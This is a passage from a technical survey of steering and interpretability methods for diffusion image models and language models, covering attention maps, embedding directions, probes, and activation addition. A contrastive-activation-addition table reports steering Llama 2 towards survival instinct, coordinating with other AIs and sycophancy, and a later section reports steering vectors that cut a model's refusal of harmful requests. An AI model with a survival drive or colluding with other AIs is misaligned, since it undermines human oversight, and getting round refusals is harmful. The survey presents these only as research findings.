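To replace a word, the rule uses M for the early steps and M* for the rest. Suppose one image position gives a weight of 0.8 to "lemon" and 0.2 to "cake". If the prompt changes to "pumpkin cake" while M is in use, the output at that position is 0.8 · v(pumpkin) + 0.2 · v(cake), so pumpkin appears where the lemon was. The old maps can preserve too much of the original image, so the user chooses when to switch to M*. When Hertz and colleagues used M for every step while changing a bicycle to a car, the result was still a bicycle.

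To refine a prompt, the user adds words, as in "children drawing of a castle next to a river". The attention maps for the original words are reused, and only the added words get newly computed maps. To reweight a word, the user multiplies its map by a number c between −2 and 2, which resembles a steering strength for a single word. This can increase or reduce the snow on a "snowy mountain", for example. The multiplication comes after the softmax, so the attention weights at each position no longer add up to 1.

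Hertz and colleagues support the method with example images. They note that the maps have low resolution, which limits precise local edits, and that the method can't move objects within the image.

### Null-text inversion

Prompt-to-Prompt needs the original image's prompt and starting noise, which a photograph doesn't have. A person or a captioning model can supply the prompt, and DDIM inversion can supply the noise, but the reconstruction often fails with classifier-free guidance. In *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models*, Mokady, Hertz and colleagues (2023) traced the failure to the guidance scale, w. In their notation, w = 1 means no guidance, and Stable Diffusion's default is 7.5. At that default, each step adds 6.5 times the difference between the prediction for the caption's embedding, C, and the prediction for the embedding of an empty prompt,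 ∅.

Inversion with a guidance scale of w = 1 yields a series of noisy latents, z*₀ to z*_T, and a noise vector that is easy to edit from. Generating from that noise with w = 7.5 adds the extra guidance term at every step, so the image drifts away from the photograph. Using w = 7.5 during inversion doesn't help, because guidance magnifies the small error in each step and can push the recovered noise outside the normal distribution from which generation starts.

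Mokady and colleagues therefore keep the w = 1 series as a target, or pivot, and generate with full guidance. At each step they adjust only the embedding of the empty prompt:

minimise over ∅ₜ: ‖z*ₜ₋₁ − zₜ₋₁(z̄ₜ, ∅ₜ, C)‖²

Here z̄ₜ is the latent that the guided run has reached. Using a separate ∅ₜ for each step reconstructs the photograph much better than sharing one vector across all steps. The caption's embedding and the model's weights don't change, so Prompt-to-Prompt can still edit the image through the caption's words. One inversion takes a minute or two and can be reused for any number of edits to the same photograph.

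*Negative-prompt Inversion* (2023) skips the optimisation by setting ∅ equal to C, arguing that the optimised ∅ₜ ends up approximately equal to C. The difference between the two predictions is then zero, so w has no effect. *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) applies the null-text method to an embedding of style settings instead of text, and reports that optimising both embeddings together made the results worse.

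### DAAM and the limits of attention maps

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, tested how well attention maps show which part of an image belongs to which word. Their method, DAAM, enlarges the maps for word k from every layer, attention head and denoising step to the size of the image and adds them up:

Dₖ(x, y) = Σ M̃ₖ(x, y)

To get a sharp outline, DAAM keeps the positions where Dₖ is at least a fraction τ of its maximum.

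Tang and colleagues generated 100 images with Stable Diffusion 2.0 from captions in COCO, a collection of labelled photographs, and outlined the objects by hand. The score is shared area divided by total area, as in GAN dissection, times 100. The first column covers only the 80 kinds of object that COCO labels:

| Method | COCO's 80 objects | All countable nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Marking the whole image | 20.4 | 21.1 |
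| STEGO, trained without labels | 35.8 | 53.6 |
| DAAM, τ = 0.4 | 64.8 | 60.7 |
| CLIPSeg, trained on outlines and text | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| Mask2Former, trained on COCO's outlines | 84.0 | 32.5 |

DAAM locates nouns fairly well for a method that wasn't trained to outline objects, although, unlike STEGO, it can use the prompt. It did nearly as well on 100 captions with randomly swapped nouns. Words such as "running" have no clear outline, so Tang and colleagues asked people to rate the maps for such words. Verbs and adjectives scored close to "good", as nouns did, while numerals and adverbs scored closer to "fair".

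Overlap between two words' maps is also linked to missing objects in the image. Tang and colleagues generated 1,000 images from prompts that named two objects. Both objects appeared in 61% of images when they were of different kinds, such as a cake and a bus, but in only 52% when they were similar, such as a giraffe and a zebra. Accuracy was above 70% when the two words' maps overlapped little and at most 36% when they overlapped heavily. The overlap may not have caused the mistakes, though. If the model draws only a giraffe, the map for "zebra" may highlight the giraffe because the image contains no zebra.

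An attention map also leaves out the size of the value vectors, which Zarei and colleagues' attention contribution includes. Keeping the maps fixed doesn't confine a word's influence to the object it describes, either. When Tang and colleagues froze all the maps for "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed" and replaced "rusty" with "wooden", the shed became wooden as well. The map for "rusty" did spread far beyond the shovel, which was some indication of the problem.

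Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*, found that a word's attention map also contains information about what the word means. They trained small nonlinear probes to identify which of ten animals or ten colours a prompt had named, using only the attention map for that word. Average accuracy for the classes they report was 93 to 98% for animals and 76 to 93% for colours. Copying an old map into a new image can therefore bring some of the old object with it. When they replaced the maps in every layer, a dog didn't fully turn into a rabbit and a black car didn't turn coral.

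The information also spreads between words. In prompts such as "an orange car", probes could often identify the colour from the map for "car", with an average accuracy of 80% for orange and 54% for white, though only 16% for yellow. The text encoder mixes information from neighbouring words into each vector, so the vector for "car" already contains some information about the colour when it reaches the U-Net.

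Liu and colleagues got better edits by copying self-attention maps, which record how much each image position draws on the others. Copying them in layers 4 to 14 kept the original shapes while letting the object change. Cross-attention maps are still commonly used to explain images. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) refines DAAM by favouring the attention heads most relevant to a concept. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses DAAM as its baseline but warns that the maps are not true object outlines.

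### Where unspecified details are settled

A prompt such as "a photo of a person" doesn't mention age or gender, yet every image has to show some age and usually a gender. No word in the prompt has an attention map for these details. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek et al., 2026) looks for the layers where these details become readable, mainly in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

They generated about 3,000 images from general prompts and recorded the activations, averaged over image positions, after each attention layer at each denoising step. A separate classifier labelled the finished images, for example as showing a man or a woman. For each layer and step, they trained a logistic-regression probe (a linear probe that outputs a probability) to predict the label from the averaged activation.

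Probes placed after self-attention layers were clearly more accurate than probes placed after cross-attention layers, and both were most accurate around the middle of the U-Net. Accuracy started low and rose during the early steps. For age, Zaleska and colleagues selected three self-attention layers: the one at the bottleneck and the first two in the expanding half. For gender, they also included the next layer.

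The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, also serve as the steering vector. Zaleska and colleagues added it from step 15 onwards, only in the pass that receives the prompt. For age, they used a steering strength of 8 to make people look older and −8 to make them look younger. To reduce bias, they picked a direction at random for each batch of images, giving each outcome an equal chance.

Their measure of bias is the distance between the actual and desired shares of each group. For two genders with a target of 50% each, a 90 to 10 split scores √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57. They compared steering after the two kinds of attention in the same blocks, and also fine-tuned each kind of layer:

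| Intervention | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Fine-tuning cross-attention | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 |
| Fine-tuning self-attention | 0.463 | 0.770 | 0.524 |

In the table, steering worked much better when the vector was added after self-attention. Image quality was similar for gender and age and somewhat worse for race. For fine-tuning, self-attention was the better choice only for gender.

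Zaleska and colleagues propose that these details have to come from the starting noise, which may contain hints of a certain hairstyle in one place and lipstick in another. Self-attention lets image positions exchange information, so it could combine these hints into one consistent person. The steering results fit this explanation but don't directly test whether positions exchange such hints.

They also argue that the model generates a man differently when the prompt asks for one than when one appears by chance. Probes distinguished the two cases from activations with 62% accuracy for men and 71% for women (guessing would give 50%). This is weak evidence for separate mechanisms, because the prompts themselves differ and those differences can affect the activations. Steering vectors from explicit prompts also reduced gender bias about as well as those from general prompts (0.087 against 0.089),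 though they changed the images more.

In the main comparison, with layers and strength chosen for each attribute, the method scored 0.087 for gender, 0.133 for age and 0.266 for race (lower is better). DiffLens, which steers at the bottleneck with a sparse autoencoder, did better on gender (0.046) and age (0.049) but worse on race (0.401).

Zaleska and colleagues tested the choice of layers most directly on SDXL, which has 70 self-attention layers. Its images for "a photo of the USA president" usually show Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden. They steered 100 images towards Obama and measured how similar the results were to the originals:

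| Layers steered | Success | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with the best probes | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 at random | 51% | 0.932 |
| All 70 | 91% | 0.779 |

Steering only the 20 best layers gave most of the effect of steering all 70 and damaged the image much less. But steering random layers still worked about half the time, so other layers also influence this detail, not just those where a probe detects it best.

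The method also worked on diffusion transformers. In example images from SANA, steering 6 of the 20 self-attention layers changed the background less than steering all 20. In FLUX, steering 10 selected layers raised the share of women from 61% to 98%, or the share of men from 39% to 95% when steering in the other direction.

### ELROND

Probes require an attribute to be named in advance. *ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) looks for unnamed variations in the images a word can produce, and controls them by changing the word's embedding. It uses the prompt "A picture of" followed by a concept, such as "cat". The prompt's embedding is the same for every image of a concept, so PCA on it would find nothing, but the images vary because each starts from different noise.

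For each concept, they generate 10,000 images and collect 10,000 gradients. To compute one gradient, they take two images, i and j, add noise to the latent of image i, and let the network estimate the clean latent, ẑ, as it does in every DDIM step. The loss is the squared distance from this estimate to image j, and its gradient with respect to the concept word's embedding e is

g = 2Jᵀ(ẑ − zⱼ), where J = ∂ẑ/∂e

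A step against g changes the word so that the estimate moves closer to image j. Multiplying by Jᵀ removes differences that the word can't affect. For example, suppose the latent has two numbers and the word affects only the first, so J = (1, 0)ᵀ. If the images differ by (3, 5)ᵀ, then Jᵀ(3, 5)ᵀ = 3, and the second difference disappears.

Skierś and colleagues collect gradients only at the highest noise level, where the prompt has the most influence. So little of image i remains at that level that the estimate must be close to an average image for the prompt, so the gradient mostly reflects how image j differs from that average.

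They then decompose the gradients with PCA or a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each gradient as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. PCA kept between 65 and 95 directions per concept. To use a direction, they multiply it by a chosen strength and add the result to e, which has 2,048 numbers in SDXL.

Skierś and colleagues checked whether the gradients find the right directions by training a small diffusion model on coloured shapes whose varying attributes they knew. They found the correct number of directions for squares (3) and triangles (4), but 8 instead of 6 for circles. The two extra directions changed the circles 6 to 9 times as much as random directions did, so the model had probably learned to respond to them.

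ELROND compared its directions with random directions of the same length in the large model. On a measure of visible difference, its directions changed pictures of cats by 0.230 and random directions changed them by 0.068. The ratios were similar for the other four concepts. This confirms that ELROND's directions affect the image, but not that each corresponds to one attribute. Some had no visible effect, and others produced only strange textures.

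The directions also restored variety to SDXL-DMD, a version of SDXL trained to generate images in far fewer steps. Its images of a concept tend to look alike. Adding three random directions from the sparse autoencoder to each prompt lowered the distance (FID) between its dog images and the full model's from 50.3 to 25.1. For monsters, the distance fell only from 104.0 to 99.6.

Skierś and colleagues repeated the search in FLUX Schnell, a diffusion transformer that takes its text vectors from both CLIP and T5. They found directions for car styles, dog breeds and poses, such as a person seen from behind. The evidence for this model consists of example images.

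### Concept Sliders

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, put the direction in the model's weights. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + α · BA

B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide, so their product has low rank. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and a rank of 4, training the correction means learning 8,000 numbers instead of a million. After training, the user can change α to strengthen the edit, weaken it or reverse it.

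To make an age slider, they train the corrected model to predict the following noise for "person":

ε(person) + η · Σₚ [ε(old person, p) − ε(young person, p)]

This resembles classifier-free guidance, except that training stores the difference in the weights. The sum runs over attributes p that should stay the same, such as different races. The age slider changed race or gender in 10% of images when trained with the full method, 36% without this sum, and 19% without the low-rank limit.

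Gandikota and colleagues compared sliders with Prompt-to-Prompt on SDXL. For age, the slider raised the match with the target description by 3.93 points, compared with 1.10 for Prompt-to-Prompt, and changed the image less (0.06 against 0.15 on a measure of visible change). For making objects rusty, both methods raised the match by about 7.6 points, but the slider again changed the image less.

Pairs of images can define a slider for an attribute that words can't describe. Gandikota and colleagues made such pairs by changing individual style channels in StyleGAN3, a successor to StyleGAN2, and trained sliders on them. The sliders controlled the cheekbones, the width of the left side of the face and the distance between the eyes. A slider called "fix hands" reduced the share of images with distorted hands from 62% to 22%, according to human raters.

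With Concept Sliders, someone must choose each attribute and train a separate adapter for it. ELROND finds many directions at once, which people then name. A slider applies to the whole image, but ELROND changes one word, so a user can separately edit a monster and a car in the same picture. Other methods lie between the two. *FreeSliders* (2025) describes Prompt Sliders, which learn a text embedding for each attribute, and offers a training-free version. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) trains one adapter and reverses its sign to switch the lights in a scene on or off.

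### The influence of the text encoder

A direction in the text embedding may reflect the language encoder more than the image model. ELROND adds its direction to a word's vector after the encoder has mixed in information from neighbouring words. When the edit was strong, changing one subject in a picture sometimes changed another.

Directions from contrasting prompts are especially prone to this problem. The age slider's unwanted changes to race and gender could come from the encoder's vectors for "old person" or from the pictures of old people in the image model's training data. Gandikota and colleagues' experiments don't distinguish between these two causes.

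ELROND depends less on the encoder because its gradients pass through the denoiser and therefore measure how the image responds. Skierś and colleagues contrast this with SliderSpace, which finds directions by applying PCA to CLIP's vectors for generated images. They moved the prompt embedding in equal steps from one concept to another, such as from "Person" to "Old person", and tracked the resulting images in CLIP's image space. Across 700 such paths, the straight-line distance between the endpoints was only 17% of the path's length.

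ELROND concludes that CLIP arranges images differently from the diffusion model. However, the average cosine similarity between consecutive steps was −0.47, close to the −0.5 expected from independent random jitter around a fixed point. Much of the path's extra length in CLIP space may therefore come from small fluctuations in CLIP's vectors rather than from curvature. With equal computing time, ELROND produced more varied images than SliderSpace for four of five concepts, though the margin for dogs was tiny. SliderSpace did better for cars.

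Although ELROND uses gradients from the denoiser, it can find only variations that changing the word's embedding can produce, because Jᵀ removes everything else. It cannot find details that depend only on the starting noise. Controlling those details requires changing the noise or activations inside the denoiser.

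## Probing and steering language models

To find directions in a language model, researchers collect its activations on written examples. They can't look for them among a million sampled codes, as GANSpace does with StyleGAN2, because no single vector determines a language model's whole output. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, whereas Stable Diffusion encodes a prompt once and keeps it fixed while the image forms.

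Language models also offer more places to add a steering vector, because there is a residual stream at every token, and a vector added at one token can influence the rest of the text through attention. A small step in StyleGAN2's latent space W changes the picture slightly, whereas a small step in a residual stream often doesn't change which token is chosen. When it does, the new token stays in the text and affects everything generated after it.

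### Linear probes in practice

A probe for a language model reads the residual stream at one layer and one token, often the last token of the text. Logistic regression, a common choice, estimates the probability of the property as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the activation, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Researchers often train one probe per layer and compare their accuracy on new examples, to see where in the model the property becomes readable. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) surveys what such probes have found. They can distinguish true statements from false ones across many topics, and linear methods can also recover information about geography and historical time. Probes on checkpoints saved during training showed that concepts related to trustworthiness become linearly separable early on.

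A probe can also score well for the wrong reason. In the medical example from the first section, the source of a text revealed much of the answer. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control that assigns each word a random label and trains the probe to predict it. A probe that succeeds has enough capacity to memorise words, so its success on the real property is weak evidence that the model represents that property.

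Another control compares the probe with a classifier that uses only which words occur in the text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. The tests included hard negatives, which are texts that use a concept's typical words in another sense. The probes reached an average AUROC of 0.940 and the word-based classifier 0.914, so using activations improved detection only slightly.

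### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no labels or training. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. It applies the model's last step to an earlier layer l:

scoresₗ = U · norm(hₗ)

Here U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the rescaling normally applied before it. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers.

The method can work because every layer adds to the same vector. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, U has the row (2, 0) for "Paris" and (0, 2) for "Rome", and there is no rescaling. At some layer h = (1, 3), so Paris scores 2 and Rome scores 6. The next layer adds (4, −1), which raises Paris by 8 to 10 and lowers Rome by 2 to 4. The researcher can see that this layer changed the prediction from Rome to Paris.

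The stream may also contain information in a form that only later layers convert into scores. This could explain why steering sometimes worked in Nadaf's experiments although the lens almost never found the answer. The lens also represents everything as single tokens, so it suits a fact with a one-word answer better than a property such as flattery.

### Early steering vectors

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, carried out something close to GAN inversion for text. For each sentence x, they searched for one vector z that makes GPT-2 generate it:

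z* = argmax Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, z)

Adding a vector, z, to a language model's hidden states can make the model reproduce a chosen sentence. Gradient descent adjusts z and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The experiments used the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 768-dimensional hidden states, and gave it only z and a start token. With z added at layer 6 or 7, the model reproduced sentences of up to 128 tokens almost perfectly, even with z added only at the first token. Other layers worked less well. On BLEU, which measures matching word sequences on a scale of 0 to 100, adding z at the input layer scored 34, and adding it just before the output scored 7.

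Subramani and colleagues also used arithmetic on the vectors to reverse the sentiment of sentences. They averaged z separately over 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from reviews, then added the difference between the averages to the vectors for other sentences. Adding the negative direction at strength 1 to the vector for "the taste is excellent!" left the sentence unchanged. Strength 1.5 gave a garbled repetition of "bitter taste", and strength 2 gave "the taste is unpleasant." The method needs a separate optimisation for each sentence, and it can only edit a sentence that already exists.

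Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced a way to compute steering vectors without optimisation. Their method, activation addition, runs the model on two prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts the activations at one layer, multiplies the difference by a strength and adds the result to the activations near the start of a new prompt. With a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2 XL, more than 90% of completions contained words about weddings, compared with about 2% without the vector. A vector meant to reduce toxicity had a smaller effect, lowering the toxicity score of Meta's OPT model from 0.134 to 0.112, while a measure of disfluency rose from 8.9 to 13.8.

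*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) uses probes to choose which attention heads to steer. It trains a probe on each head's output, selects the heads whose probes best distinguish true answers from false ones, and shifts those heads' activations in the direction from the mean for false answers to the mean for true ones.

### Contrastive activation addition in Llama 2

A vector from one pair of prompts picks up whatever else differs between them. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this noise by averaging over many pairs. Each pair consists of the same two-option question, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour and once by the other letter. At the position of the letter, they computed

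v = (1/N) · Σ [h(question, matching letter) − h(question, other letter)]

"A" and "B" have different activations, but this difference largely averages out because the matching answer is sometimes A and sometimes B. In PCA plots, activations separated by behaviour from about a third of the way through the model. For refusal in the 7-billion-parameter version, the separation appeared suddenly between layers 9 and 10.

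They tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13. They then scaled the vectors for the seven behaviours to a common length and added them at every token after the user's question. The table gives the 13-billion-parameter chat model's average probability of the matching answer on 50 new questions. For the last two columns, they also requested the behaviour in a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation).

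| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | Unsteered | Vector added | Prompt only | Prompt and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Accepting changes to itself | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring a smaller reward now | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
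| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The vector and the prompt together beat either one alone for five behaviours. Sycophancy was the exception to the general pattern, since adding its vector slightly lowered the score. The effects also carried over to free-text answers. Adding the vector raised GPT-4's average rating of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers for every behaviour except refusal, where it stayed the same.

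Panickssery and colleagues conclude that steering hardly affects general ability. On two-option questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the unsteered model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63, and the steered versions ranged from 0.57 to 0.65. But guessing would score 0.5, so subtracting the hallucination vector, which produced the lowest score, removed almost half of the model's advantage over guessing.

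### The linear representation hypothesis

Most steering methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. An activation is then approximately a weighted sum:

h ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ

Each v is the direction for one concept, and each f is how strongly that concept is present. Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch gave the hypothesis a formal version. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates it, a direction v represents a yes-or-no attribute if a step along it makes the attribute more probable in the output:

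P(attribute | h + a·v) > P(attribute | h), for a > 0

In this definition, h is the final vector, which the model converts directly into token scores. Most steering is applied in the middle layers, and later layers then process the change, so a direction that works on the final vector may not work in the middle layers.

A model needs to represent far more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions. Under the superposition hypothesis, it does this by using directions that are almost, but not exactly, at right angles to each other. Many such directions are available because two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional stream typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a linear decoder must be able to read each one. However,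 the directions interfere with each other, so a step along one also moves slightly along many others.

The linear representation hypothesis is probably true of some concepts and false of others. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) notes that some features need more than one dimension. Days of the week, for instance, form a circle in some models. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the name covers a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

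Two groups of activations can also differ in ways that their means don't show. Suppose one coordinate takes the values −3 and 3 for one group and −1 and 1 for the other. The difference of means is zero, although the spread distinguishes the groups perfectly. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called HiDRA, which multiplies activations by a large random matrix and applies a simple nonlinear function, so that a difference in spread can become a difference in means. HiDRA adds the steering vector in the resulting space and then maps the result back.

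### Comparison with GAN attribute directions

Steering a language model uses largely the same method as editing faces in an image model. Radford and colleagues computed their glasses direction as a difference of means, and Turner and colleagues name smile directions in image models as a forerunner of their method. In both kinds of model, the researcher chooses a layer and a strength, the direction picks up other attributes that correlate with the intended one in the examples, and large steps degrade the output.

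StyleGAN2 generates the image in one pass, whereas contrastive activation addition adds the vector again at every new token. The language model also continues from text that earlier steps have already changed, so small disturbances can build up. Users can also simply ask a language model for formal text instead of steering it, an option StyleGAN2 did not offer.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

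AxBench made this comparison directly by having steered models follow ordinary instructions while expressing each of 500 concepts. Another language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and an answer with any zero gets 0. The table shows scores averaged over both sizes of Gemma 2 and two layers in each.

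| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a learned low-rank change to activations | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction learned by gradient descent | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
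| Linear probe weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting was the best steering method, and the difference of means scored only about a quarter as high. Linear probes were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. One reason may be that a good classifier gives more weight to coordinates with little noise. Suppose the means of two groups differ by (2, 2), and the variance within each group is 4 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the second. The best linear classifier divides each difference by the variance, which gives (0.5, 20). Adding that vector changes the second coordinate 40 times as much as the first and produces a combination found in neither group.

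The sparse autoencoder features did badly even though the concepts came from a list of labels for such features. Those labels may be part of the problem. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used supervision to select and label features, which then scored close to LoRA on AxBench.

### Side effects

AxBench checks for unwanted changes only in instruction-following and fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also tests knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, social bias, truthfulness and refusal. It compares 23 methods on the same two Gemma models, varying the strength of each method where possible. No activation steering method induced the target concept more strongly than prompting without causing larger side effects on average.

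A-PSR, which learns a direction and adjusts its strength for each token, produced the strongest concept expression. It raised the concept score by 1.30 points on the larger model, but with an average normalised loss of 0.12 across the side-effect measures. Some weak interventions slightly improved other abilities, and reversing the vector removed these gains or turned them into losses. This suggests that the directions encode other concepts along with the target, as GAN directions do.

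Yang and colleagues also tested English-trained methods on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. These are some of the results for the smaller model. The last column gives the share of the overall improvement that remained in the other languages, and the rest refer to English.

| Method | Concept gain | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
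| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

The difference of means expressed the concept equally well in the other languages, but it reduced relevance and fluency more than twice as much. It needed only a few examples to reach much of its full effect. Ten of the 23 methods, including HiDRA, linear probes and sparse autoencoder features, improved the overall score by less than 0.1 even in English.

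### Separability of the examples

Averages hide large differences between concepts. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which vectors will work. They computed contrastive vectors for 38 datasets in six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They defined steerability as the slope of a line: how much the score of the desired answer, minus that of the undesired one, rises as the steering strength increases. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

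SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance with the property + total variance without it)

In the six-sentence example from the first section, v = (3, 1), so ‖v‖² = 10. Each coordinate has a variance of 1 within each group, so the SNR is 10 / 4 = 2.5. If the sentences in each group were twice as spread out around the same averages, the variances would quadruple and the SNR would fall to 0.625.

Across models, layers and datasets, SNR correlated with steerability at 0.76, and at 0.74 after controlling for either dataset or layer. To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from a known true direction plus a random selection of other features. SNR closely tracked the cosine similarity between the computed vector and the true direction (rank correlation 0.91). It depended much less on how many other features were active, and hardly at all on how much the features overlapped.

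On this account, steering often fails because the examples give a poor estimate of the direction. A user could check the SNR before steering, with almost no extra computation. But Bhattarai and Alhanai did not test whether making the groups more separable improves steering. They also measured only multiple-choice answers, so a vector with a high SNR could still make free-form text worse.

### Sharp directions

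Even a vector with a good SNR can contain a component to which the later layers overreact. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, looked for such components with second derivatives. Their loss L is the negative log probability of a word that signals the desired behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. The steering Hessian H contains the second derivatives of L with respect to the steering vector, averaged over prompts. Its main part is

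H ≈ a² · average of JᵀSJ

where a is the steering strength, J is the rate at which the token scores change with the activation, and S is a matrix computed from the token probabilities. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the sharp directions, along which a small step changes the scores most.

Haas and colleagues used the similar matrix JᵀJ in diffusion models, where the directions with the largest effect opened a mouth or closed the eyes. In language models, according to Azizi and colleagues, the effect of such directions varies erratically from prompt to prompt. They estimated the 15 sharpest directions from 12 prompts and subtracted them from the steering vector:

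v(cleaned) = v − Σ (eᵢ · v) eᵢ

The sharp part held only 1 to 5% of the vector's squared length. With 5% removed, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is √0.95, or about 0.975.

The experiments covered sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, at three layers each. A result counted as wrong whenever the undesired word was more probable than the desired one, even if that was already true without steering. By this measure, steering with the sharp part alone gave the wrong result on 53 to 100% of inputs, depending on the condition, but random directions also did so on 60 to 86% of inputs in most conditions.

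The experiments with longer texts are stronger evidence. Removing the sharp part improved the results in all 25 conditions tested. In tests meant to make Qwen2.5-7B refuse harmful requests more often, the ordinary vector lowered its refusal rate from 78% to 36–44%, while the cleaned vector raised it to 88–98%. Reversing the ordinary vector did not solve the problem, giving a refusal rate of 68% at layer 10, compared with 98% for the cleaned vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sharp part made up 2.6% of the vector's squared length, yet steering with it alone changed the next-token probabilities about as much as steering with the whole vector.

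Azizi and colleagues computed each vector from only 20 pairs of examples, whereas Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds. Some of what the cleaning removes may be noise that more examples would have averaged out.

### Basins and steering strength

A good direction also needs the right strength. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied how later layers respond as an activation x moves gradually towards another direction u. They turned x through an angle θ while keeping its length fixed:

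x(θ) = ‖x‖ · (cos θ · x/‖x‖ + sin θ · u)

where u has length 1 and is at right angles to x. They passed every point on this circle through several layers and measured how fast the output moved as θ changed. Where it moves slowly, the layers pull neighbouring activations together, and Finlayson and colleagues call such a region a basin. Activations from real text lay in separate basins with fast-moving barriers between them. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance usually shared one basin.

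If activations lie in basins, the later layers would pull a slightly shifted activation back to where it started, which would explain why weak steering often does nothing. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, refusals and ordinary answers occupied different basins. Moving the activation into the refusal basin at only the first token of the answer made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

Activations lie at different distances from the next basin, so a fixed steering strength falls short for some and overshoots for others. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese with a difference of means. Their adaptive method sets the strength for each token so that the activation lands at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. The table gives the share of 10,000 tokens in each collection for which the model's top choice was Chinese. They tuned the fixed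 strength on separate Wikipedia text.

| Steering strength | Wikipedia | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, not tuned | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| Fixed, tuned | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Best strength for each token, found by trial | 79.1% | 82.4% |

The adaptive method beat the tuned strength by 1 percentage point on Wikipedia and by 3 points on text unlike the tuning data. The bottom row shows that the slowest point of a basin is often not the best place to land. Some activations, mainly those in the middle of a word, did not produce Chinese at any strength.

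## Sparse autoencoders in language models and image generators

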